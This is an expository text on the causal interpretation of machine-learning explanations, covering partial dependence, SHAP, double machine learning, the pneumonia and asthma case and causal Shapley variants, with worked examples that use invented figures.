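### Credit notices and discrimination audits

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason differed depending on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

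They recommend basing notices on the average over many models. But the lender used one model to reject the applicant, and the average partly describes models that had no role in the decision. If that model relied on salary alone, reporting a tie between salary and bonus would be misleading. The lender could instead explain the model it used, and name the group "income" when the order of features within it is fragile. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that even an accurate reason doesn't identify what the applicant should change.

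The same distinction applies to audits. Caraker and colleagues call audits for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, since retraining could reverse the ranking of, say, zip code and income. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to judge a lender's training procedure from one model, but less of a problem for one who has access to the model in use and can change the zip code to see whether the prediction changes.

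When a model is secret, estimating the range of a feature's importance across many models that imitate it is safer than relying on a single imitation. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting rearrest, by considering all the models in a flexible class that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relied on these features as much as COMPAS does, and it does not rule out a smaller influence.

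## When does an explanation reveal a cause in the world?

An auditor can change the zip code on a loan application to see whether the output of the lender's model changes, but the result does not show whether moving to another neighborhood would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when such an edit does reveal a cause in the world. For a feature with the values 0 and 1, they switch it from 0 to 1 in every case, leave the other features alone, and average the changes in the prediction. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

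- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model has learned the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- Variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel out.

The wet-ground forecast fails the first condition because it has no record of today's weather. Even when all four conditions hold, an indirect cause scores zero, as with the drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure.

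When some causes are unmeasured, features that are not causes can have nonzero averages. Cheng and colleagues also rule out any causal reading if an unmeasured cause of the outcome is unrelated to the features. This rule seems too strict, since such a cause only adds noise to the outcome.

### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence matches the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993. Pearl's formula calculates the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened.

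Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 20 percent of the mild cases and 80 percent of the severe ones, with these results:

| Invented recovery rates | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90% | 50% |
| Without the drug | 80% | 40% |

The drug raises recovery by 10 points in both groups. But 80 percent of the patients who take it are severely ill, so their overall recovery rate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58 percent. Among those who do not take it, the rate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 percent.

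Suppose the hospital gave everyone the drug. Half of the patients would still arrive severely ill, because the drug doesn't affect how ill they are on arrival. If treated and untreated patients with the same severity are otherwise comparable, each severity group would recover at the rate the table gives for treated patients. The overall recovery rate would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent, compared with 60 percent if no one received the drug.

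Written generally, with X for the drug and C for the other features, the two calculations differ only in their weights:

seeing: E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c | X = x)

doing: E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

The second line is back-door adjustment. A model trained to minimize squared error tries to learn the average outcome for each combination of features, f(x, c) = E[Y | X = x, C = c]. If it succeeds, we can put f into the second line:

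E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ f(x, c) × P(C = c).

In a data set of N cases, each case has a weight of 1/N, so the right-hand side becomes the average prediction with X set to x in every case, which is the partial dependence of f on X.

The "doing" line holds only if C meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts. No feature in C may be an effect of X, direct or indirect. C must also block every back-door path, meaning every route in the causal graph that connects X to Y and starts with an arrow into X. In the hospital, the only such path is

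drug ← severity → recovery,

and including severity in C blocks it. If two arrows on a path meet head to head, as in A → B ← D, then B is a common effect, also called a collider. Such a path is already blocked, and including B or one of its effects in C can open it.

Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires at least three things: a model that predicts well enough to be close to the true relationship, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal graph and check the criterion, and a suitable tool such as a partial dependence plot or individual curves.

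A low test error is weak evidence for the first requirement, because back-door adjustment needs a correct prediction for every combination of x and c, including rare ones. If the doctors had given the drug to every severe patient, the data would contain no untreated severe patients, and the model would have to extrapolate to predict their outcomes. Adjustment matters most when a confounder is strong, but a strong confounder also makes the features dependent, which is when partial dependence is least reliable.

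Knowing when things happened can help with the second requirement. Zhao and Hastie used data on 39,797 online news articles to estimate how an emotional title affects the number of times people share an article. Editors usually settle the title late in the process, so the other features are unlikely to be its effects. Articles with extreme titles got up to 30 percent more shares, but the effect estimated from the partial dependence plot was at most 10 percent.

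They also estimated the effect of air pollution on Boston house prices, assuming that pollution influences none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. In plots from three kinds of tree-based model, prices barely changed until nitric oxides reached a fairly high level, and then fell. They could not tell whether pollution or a confounder missing from the data caused the fall, and no plot of the model could distinguish the two.

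### Missing confounders, mediators and common effects

If the hospital had not recorded severity, the best model would predict a 58 percent chance of recovery with the drug and 72 percent without it. Its partial dependence plot would show recovery 14 points lower with the drug, even though the drug raises recovery by 10 points. A better algorithm or data from more patients would not fix this, because 58 and 72 percent are the correct predictions when the drug is the only input.

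A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. In the Boston data, house prices tend to be higher farther from the main employment centers. But in a random forest, the individual curves for distance slope downward, mostly at short distances. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the center when everything else is equal, but that central districts may have more crime. The curves hold the other features fixed, including crime, so they leave out any effect of distance that works through crime.

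The total effect of X is the overall difference that changing X makes, and its controlled direct effect is the difference it makes with the mediators held fixed. A family choosing between two otherwise similar districts needs the direct effect, while a planner deciding where to put a new employment center would want the total effect. Zhao and Hastie take the raw trend as the total effect, arguing that nothing else in the data determines location. Their interpretation also requires that no unmeasured factor, such as a coastline, influenced both where the centers developed and house prices.

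Adding a common effect to the model can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose diseases A and B are unrelated, and a clinic records a symptom score equal to the severity of A plus the severity of B plus noise. If A, B and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and are normally distributed, the best prediction of B is

predicted B = ½ × (symptom score − A).

The partial dependence plot for A falls by half a unit for each unit increase in A. Among patients with the same symptom score, those with milder A probably have more of B, so the prediction is sound. But curing A would not make B worse. Without the symptom score, the model would correctly give A no weight. Including every available feature therefore doesn't make a model safe for causal interpretation.

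### A simulated subscription business

The SHAP documentation includes a warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, among them Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true causes of renewal, and trained XGBoost on eight features to predict who would renew. They withheld from the model how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

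The features with the highest SHAP importance were the discount each customer received, the money spent advertising to them and the number of bugs they reported. In the simulation, two of these features have no effect on renewal, and the third has the opposite effect to the one SHAP appears to show. A manager looking for ways to keep customers might be misled by starting with these three.

| Feature | Pattern in SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
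|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewal | None | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Discount | Larger discount, less renewal | Small and positive | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewal | None | Stands in for usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Weakly positive | More strongly positive | A mediator takes much of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference |

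The published code adds up each customer's influences to get the log odds of renewal. One extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26, which would raise a 50 percent chance of renewal to 78 percent. Going from no discount to the maximum of 50 percent adds only 0.175, which would raise the same chance to 54 percent. The sales force gives larger discounts to customers who need the product less, and this difference in need outweighs the benefit of the discount.

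Customers' need for the product also explains why those who report more bugs are more likely to renew. Customers who need the product more use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them. Each bug they run into slightly lowers the chance of renewal, while reporting it makes no difference. The model correctly predicts that customers who report many bugs are likely to renew, so the finance department could use it to forecast revenue. But adding bugs would slightly reduce renewals.

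Ad spend has no unmeasured confounder. The company spends more on active users and on those with a recent upgrade, and the model includes both activity and upgrades as features. The best possible predictor would therefore ignore ad spend. XGBoost uses it because its settings favor simple models, and ad spend summarizes the two features in one. This error comes from the model, not from missing data, so it falls under Zhao and Hastie's first requirement. It is also the hardest of these errors to notice, because people already expect advertising to work.

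Usage and upgrades carry the same information as ad spend, so a model could predict about as well without it. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) found more generally that removing a feature with a high Shapley value need not hurt a model's predictions, and removing one with a low value may. They also concluded that a feature's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the outcome.

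In the simulation, each sales call adds one recorded interaction with the customer. The code shows that a call adds 0.035 to the log odds directly, 0.105 through the interaction and 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Because the model includes interactions as a feature, SHAP attributes much of the effect of calls to that feature. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This works because calls are random in the simulation, so nothing confounds their effect.

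The regional economy is independent of every other feature and of both unmeasured variables, and SHAP recovered its effect well. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon unless the data contain an experiment. An analyst can check whether a feature depends on the other measured features, but needs knowledge of the business to rule out dependence on unmeasured variables.

### Double machine learning

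For ad spend, Dillon and colleagues replaced the SHAP plot with double machine learning, a method that Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018. It estimates the effect of one chosen feature:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders, and record the residuals. Here, the residual is how much more or less the company spent on each customer than usage, upgrades and the other features would suggest.
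2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and record those residuals too.
3. Regress the outcome's residuals on the feature's residuals. The slope is the estimated average effect.

Yule's partial regression theorem of 1907 describes the same procedure for linear equations. The new method uses flexible models for the first two steps, so it can account for effects of the confounders that a weighted sum would miss. If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than predicted would renew more often than predicted.

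The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), but this does not prove that the effect is zero. In the code, ad spend is an amount determined by usage and upgrades, multiplied by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. The residuals are therefore small, and the test could probably have missed a modest effect.

The same method failed for the discount. It estimated a large negative effect, even with all seven other features as controls. None of them fully captures need, so the discount's residuals still contain part of it. Customers with unexpectedly small discounts tend to need the product more than expected, and such customers renew. Double machine learning adjusts for measured confounders better than a partial dependence plot does, but both methods assume that the analyst has measured all the confounders.

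The analyst also has to choose the controls. To find the total effect of sales calls, the analyst must leave interactions out of the first two steps, because calls cause interactions. Dillon and colleagues advise that controlling for a feature is generally safer when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split an effect, while omitting a necessary one creates the appearance of effects that do not exist. This advice is reasonable for mediators but not for common effects. In the clinic example, controlling for the symptom score makes disease A appear to protect against disease B.

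When an important confounder is unmeasured, the most dependable solution is to randomize. The company could assign discounts by lottery, so that they no longer depend on need. If it can't do that, some statistical methods use partial randomness. The company might email a random selection of customers to encourage them to try a new feature, and then compare their renewals with those of the other customers. It could also introduce a change in some regions before others, or compare customers just above and below a cutoff for special treatment, such as $5,000 in monthly revenue.

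### The pneumonia model

A well-known case in medicine dates from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11 percent of the patients had died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a rule learner, on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

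The models did well by the study's main measure. A doctor might send home the patients a model predicts will survive, so the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. When a model classified about 30 percent of the patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5 percent of that group had died.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One set of its rules labeled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, a death rate that met the clinicians' target of about 1 percent. But every patient in the data had been hospitalized. Ambrosino and colleagues point out that any model trained on such records relies on the assumption that low-risk inpatients would be no more likely to die at home. They planned to test this assumption on data that included outpatients.

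The assumption was probably wrong for people with asthma. Rich Caruana, who took part in the 1997 study, later reported with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their risk below the average.

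Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 20 percent of asthmatics who stay at home, 5 percent of those in intensive care and 11 percent of other inpatients. A model trained on the hospital records would correctly predict a 5 percent risk of death for an asthmatic. If doctors sent asthmatics home because of this low figure, 20 percent would die.

The causal graph here differs from that of the wet-ground example. If the account is right, asthma did lower the risk of death in these hospitals, through the care that it led to:

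asthma → intensive care → survival.

Intensive care is a mediator that was not among the 46 features. The researchers wanted to use the model to change patients' care, so they needed the risk under do(treated at home), which they could not get from the inpatient records for any patient.

The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team considered them too risky to try on patients. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women. If they had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing the coefficient.

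Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records and fitted a generalized additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of features. Its area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. People could read each of its 56 terms as a graph, and one again showed asthma lowering the risk.

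The graphs also revealed suspicious patterns that the earlier study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients get more care and get it sooner. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. Nobody would conclude that skipping the test protects patients, but nothing in the model distinguishes this pattern from the effect of age or fever.

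A readable model therefore let doctors find the problem but did not solve it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting the term would give an asthmatic roughly the average risk of 11 percent, still far below 20 percent. To redraw the graph correctly, a doctor would have to know the 20 percent figure from another source. Either repair also depends on someone recognizing that a pattern is implausible, which is easy for asthma but harder for a less familiar feature. Caruana and colleagues write that a similar model for hospital readmissions "is not causal", and they leave it to experts to work out the causes behind its terms.

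A partial dependence plot of the neural network would probably have exposed the asthma effect too, but that tool did not exist yet. Whether someone finds the pattern in a plot or by reading the model's parts, they still have to think of the treatment missing from the data.

### Causal claims in applied research

Researchers often draw conclusions that these tools cannot support. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report three kinds of claim in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They do not count how often each occurs.

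They classify all three as causal misreadings that need strong assumptions about the data-generating process. This is true of the third statement, but the other two are about the model, and anyone who can run the model can check them. The second is usually false even for a linear model. In the school example, the student's Portuguese grade had a score of 1.89, but raising the grade by one point would raise the prediction by only 0.77.

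Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things a paper should report, such as the baseline and how the method fills in absent features. The checklist would prevent much of the confusion between versions of SHAP. None of the items is specifically about confounders, although the last one covers known failure modes.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues measured how common the problem is in business research. From more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, they collected 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42 percent used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model, and another 15 percent were ambiguous. Leading journals published 76 percent of the papers that drew conclusions about the data and 73 percent of the whole sample, so strict peer review does not seem to have helped.

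The researchers counted any claim about how a feature relates to the outcome in the data, so some of these conclusions were about association rather than cause. Others recommended action. For example, one paper on hotels used SHAP to identify what drives guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

To test whether such conclusions could be right, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear rule for approval, and trained a neural network that was 86 percent accurate. They then checked whether each feature's SHAP value had the same sign as its true effect, and found that SHAP did no better than random numbers. They ran a second test on 100 simulated data sets with independent features, using models that were 82 to 99 percent accurate. SHAP usually got fewer than half the signs right when there were more than 20 features.

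These results are less damaging to SHAP than they look. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so the result has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the feature is below average. For a symmetrically distributed feature, that happens in half of all cases, even if the model is perfect. One simulated applicant had no late payments, which gave him his largest positive SHAP value. The researchers treat that as an error because late payments lower the chance of approval, but the positive value correctly reflects that having none helped him. The mistake is to read the SHAP value as a slope. An analyst who plots SHAP values against the feature's values would avoid it.

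When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the features rose from about 0 to 0.6. The remaining errors decreased when the features were independent and when the model was more accurate, but persisted even when the area under the curve was 0.99. In the simulation, being married helped an applicant directly and also made it more likely that someone would co-sign the loan. Both effects were positive, but with this link in place, SHAP and LIME almost never got the sign for marriage right.

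This was also an easy test, because the approval rule was linear and, in the main simulation, the model had every feature the rule used. There was therefore no unmeasured confounder like the need for the product in the subscription example. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. Zhao and Hastie are more optimistic about causal readings, but they also advise that a partial dependence plot can suggest a causal hypothesis and should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

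## Can causal knowledge be built into an explanation?

People often know something about the causes behind their data, for example that the season affects the temperature and not the reverse. Several methods take such knowledge as an input, usually as a causal graph. Most of them are versions of the Shapley value. They change the orders in which features can be revealed, or how v(S), the value of knowing the features in S, treats the unknown features.

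### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. Instead of averaging a feature's contribution over all orders, they average only over those in which causes come before their effects:

φⱼ = average over the permitted orders of [v(j and the features before it) − v(the features before it)].

It uses the value function v from conditional SHAP, so a cause gets credit for the information it gives about its effects, while an effect gets credit only for what it adds to the information from its causes.

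Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change v instead. If K stands for the known features, k for their values and R for the rest, then

v(S) = E[f(k, R) | do(K = k)].

One way to build causal knowledge into an explanation is to give the absent features the values they would have if someone set the known ones. Setting a feature changes the features it affects, but not the ones that cause it. Janzing and colleagues arrived at marginal SHAP because they intervened only on the values entered into a program, and those values can't influence each other.

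Both methods explain the model's output. The graph describes the world, but the quantity they divide among the features is still a prediction.

The earlier example of two features that are always equal shows how much an explanation can depend on the causal graph. Each feature is 1 in half of the cases, the model is f = x₁, and the input is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the methods have to divide a difference of 1/2 between the two features.

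| Assumed graph | Causal: x₁, x₂ | Asymmetric: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A third variable causes both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, and the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1. Whichever feature is set first gets the whole increase of 1/2, so each causal Shapley value is 1/4. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so x₂ gets a value of 0. The values differ only because of the assumed graph, since the model, the data and the prediction are the same in both cases. An analyst who drew the arrow the wrong way could not discover the mistake from the data.

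*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example of the last row. A business predicts its profit from ice cream sales, which rise and fall with shark attacks because the two share a cause. Conditional SHAP gives shark attacks a value of 1/4. The asymmetric version would too, because neither feature causes the other, so both orders count. Causal Shapley values give shark attacks a value of zero.

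### Season and temperature

When one feature causes another, the methods differ in how they divide the prediction between the two. Suppose that a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, adding 150 rentals per degree, and that the average temperature over the year is 15 degrees. On any 13-degree day, the prediction is 300 rentals below average. Suppose also that the usual temperature is 17 degrees in early October and 5 degrees in early December.

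| Method (invented figures) | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Asymmetric | +300 | −600 | −1,500 | +1,200 |
| Causal | +150 | −450 | −750 | +450 |

Heskes and colleagues compared these methods on a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, and 6,241 for December 3, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions in the same way, attributing them mainly to temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the emphasis on the season, and causal Shapley values credited both temperature and season. Unlike marginal SHAP, these two methods show that 13 degrees is cold for October but warm for December.

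Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal version because people tend to explain events by comparing them with what is normal, but they say user studies must still confirm that it meets practitioners' needs. Marginal SHAP is still better for describing what the model itself computes.

Asymmetric values also have a technical weakness, because they can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow with a strength of zero. In the example of two independent coins and a model that outputs 1 when they land differently, each coin has a Shapley value of 1/4 whenever the output is 1. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first coin to the second leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second. Causal Shapley values stay the same. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may suit chains of events with a clear order in time.

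### Causal dependence plots

Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen applied the same idea to plots in 2023. Like a partial dependence plot, a causal dependence plot of the total effect sets one feature to a value v in every case, but it also updates the features that the changed one influences:

plot at v = average of f(features after do(X = v)).

The analyst has to supply equations for these influences as well as a graph. In the example with f = x₁, the partial dependence plot for x₂ is flat. The causal dependence plot rises from 0 to 1 if x₂ causes x₁, and is flat otherwise. Like causal Shapley values, the causal dependence plot explains the model's output, so a steep curve shows that the prediction would change after an intervention. The outcome would change with it only if the model had captured the effect correctly.

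### Explaining the outcome itself

Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022 to explain the outcome instead of the prediction. They replace f with the outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)].

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of Shapley value using salaries as an example. Age influences education, and both influence seniority and pay. To calculate the value of knowing someone's education, marginal SHAP draws seniority without regard to education, although a degree may lead to promotion. Conditional SHAP adjusts both seniority and age to match the person's education, although education doesn't affect age. Do-Shapley values adjust seniority but not age.

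For education alone, the back-door adjustment described earlier gives v, with age as the confounder. Every other set of features may need its own formula and fitted models, and ten features have 1,024 sets. Parafita and colleagues therefore train one causal model of the whole data set, with a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. To simulate an intervention, they replace a variable's function with a fixed value and generate new data. If the graph is correct and the data are in principle sufficient to determine the effect, a well-trained model estimates the effect correctly even if its functions differ from the real ones.

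Their method also evaluates fewer sets, partly because any feature that doesn't cause the outcome, directly or indirectly, has a do-Shapley value of zero. Exact computation time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

Explaining the outcome requires more of the data than explaining a model, because we can run f on inputs that never occur but cannot observe outcomes for them. Parafita and colleagues therefore assume that every combination of values is possible, which rules out features that are always equal.

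### Suppressor variables

A causal graph can also help interpret suppressor variables, which are features that improve a prediction only by removing noise from another feature. One example is the father's chest girth in Pearson's regression.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, define suppressors by their position in the graph. A suppressor is connected to the outcome through a collider, or common effect. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

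diabetes → glucose reading ← breakfast.

The reading equals 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + noise, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, which is unrelated to their carbohydrate intake.

Suppose a patient ate 90 units of carbohydrates at breakfast and has a reading of 135. The reading alone implies a 37 percent probability of diabetes. Once the doctor knows about the breakfast, the probability falls to 1.6 percent, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give breakfast a negative score, which someone could misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

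The cc-Shapley method (short for "causal context") observes the feature it is scoring, but intervenes on the others:

contribution of feature j = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading to 135 by hand, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast provides no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero.

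We can calculate each method's result for this patient, assuming the best possible model. The figures are in percentage points, and the patient's probability is 13.4 points below the 15 percent average.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −17.7 | +4.3 | −13.4 |
| Causal Shapley | −27.2 | +13.8 | −13.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −13.4 | −13.4 |
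| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +4.3 | +4.3 |

Martin and Haufe call the negative causal Shapley value for breakfast false. It is false as a statement about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, which lowers its prediction when the patient has eaten more. The do-Shapley values are correctly zero, because neither eating breakfast nor changing a reading causes diabetes, but they don't help a researcher looking for signs of the disease.

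cc-Shapley gives the glucose reading credit even though it is an effect of diabetes. Its scores therefore measure association without the distortion from colliders, and do not identify causes. Martin and Haufe accept that the scores no longer add up to the prediction. For this patient, that is a serious drawback, because a total of +4.3 suggests a higher risk than average when the risk is far below average.

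Asymmetric values also give breakfast a score of zero, and they do add up. Martin and Haufe object that these values treat mediators inconsistently. A feature gets credit if it affects the outcome through a mediator, but not if the outcome affects it through a mediator, because the mediator then comes first in the order. The feature may still be just as informative on its own.

They tested their method on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features. In each, they compared a feature's coefficient when that feature was used alone with its coefficient after they added a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, while intervening on it left the coefficient the same.

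In another simulation, a model predicted diabetes from body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. A high body mass index raised the risk, but its conditional Shapley values suggested that it lowered the risk. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins and a graph from earlier research to predict the level of the protein PKA. A second protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA on its own. Conditional Shapley values made the relationship look mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept it positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because, as the two-coin example shows, agreement with the simple association does not prove that a score is right.

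### When the graph is unknown

All of these methods need knowledge that analysts often lack. Heskes and colleagues reduce the requirement to a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into causally ordered groups and states whether the features within each group depend on each other because they share a cause or because they influence each other. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if they influence each other.

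For the bike rentals, they placed the long-term trend first, then two variables for the season, then all the weather variables. They did not know how the weather variables affect each other in detail, so they assumed mutual influence. Ordering the variables this way requires much less knowledge than a full graph, but the analyst must still make the choice that determined the answers for the two equal features.

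Another option is to learn the graph from data. Its main limitation is that different graphs can imply the same pattern of dependence. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) gives this example:

- x₁ → x₂ → x₃
- x₁ ← x₂ ← x₃
- x₁ ← x₂ → x₃

In all three, x₁ and x₃ are dependent but become independent once x₂ is known, so tests of independence can't distinguish the three, however large the sample. The paper's own method looks only for the features directly connected to the outcome, which is faster and more reliable than learning the whole graph. It assumes that the data contain all common causes.

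If effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, we can infer the direction of a causal arrow from the data. When we regress an effect on its cause, the residuals are independent of the cause. When we regress the cause on the effect, the residuals are uncorrelated with the effect but not independent of it. An algorithm called LiNGAM uses this difference to find the graph, and Martin and Haufe used a version of it in their 3,000 linear systems.

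*Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2026) computes causal Shapley values for every graph that the data can't tell apart, and reports them all. For the two equal features, the list would contain the pairs (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so an analyst would know that the data don't settle whether x₂ deserves credit. In most of the paper's tests, these explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional SHAP values were, even when the algorithm had learned the wrong set of graphs.

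### A network trained on simulated causes

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, dispense with an explicit graph. They trained a neural network to estimate the causal effect of every feature directly from a table of data:

1. Generate a random causal system, and use it to simulate a table of features and outcomes.
2. Intervene on each feature in the simulation to find its true effect.
3. Show the network only the table, and train it to predict the effects.
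4. Repeat with new systems, for 150,000 training steps.

With each feature scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the effect is

(E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / standard deviation of Y.

This is an average effect on the real-world outcome and involves no predictive model. A feature that acts only through a mediator can therefore score highly, such as the drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure.

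The simulated systems came from eleven families, including linear, nonlinear and partly hidden ones. Flaxman and colleagues tested the network on new systems and measured the correlation between estimated and true effects. These are the results for five features:

| Type of system | FADO | Best method that learns a graph | Simple correlation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
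| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Random neural network | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Mixed types of feature | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Only LiNGAM beat FADO, on the linear systems that meet LiNGAM's assumptions. SHAP's low scores are unsurprising, since it was not designed to estimate causal effects.

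FADO still relies on causal assumptions, which are in its training data. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal network of this kind outputs an average over all the causal systems that fit the table, weighted by how common they were in training. Suppose a feature and an outcome are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 and no confounder. The effect is 1.6 if the feature causes the outcome and 0 if the outcome causes the feature. A network trained on equal numbers of both kinds of system would output 0.8, which is wrong in either case, and more data would not correct it.

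FADO did less well outside the simulated families, in a test that combined features from a real study with simulated outcomes and decoys that had no causal effect. It correctly estimated almost no effect for random noise. But its average estimate for proxies, which are merely correlated with a true cause, was between 0.18 and 0.53, compared with less than 0.02 for an ordinary linear regression. For decoys computed from the outcome itself, FADO's estimates ranged from 0.35 to 1.12, which was better than the regression's 1.04 to 1.86. The paper's statement that FADO reliably reduces proxies to zero is therefore too strong.

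FADO also failed a test on a real marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers to email. It estimated the email's effect as −0.01, missing the effect found in the experiment. It estimated an effect of 1.03 for a decoy variable derived from the outcome, which SHAP also ranked first.

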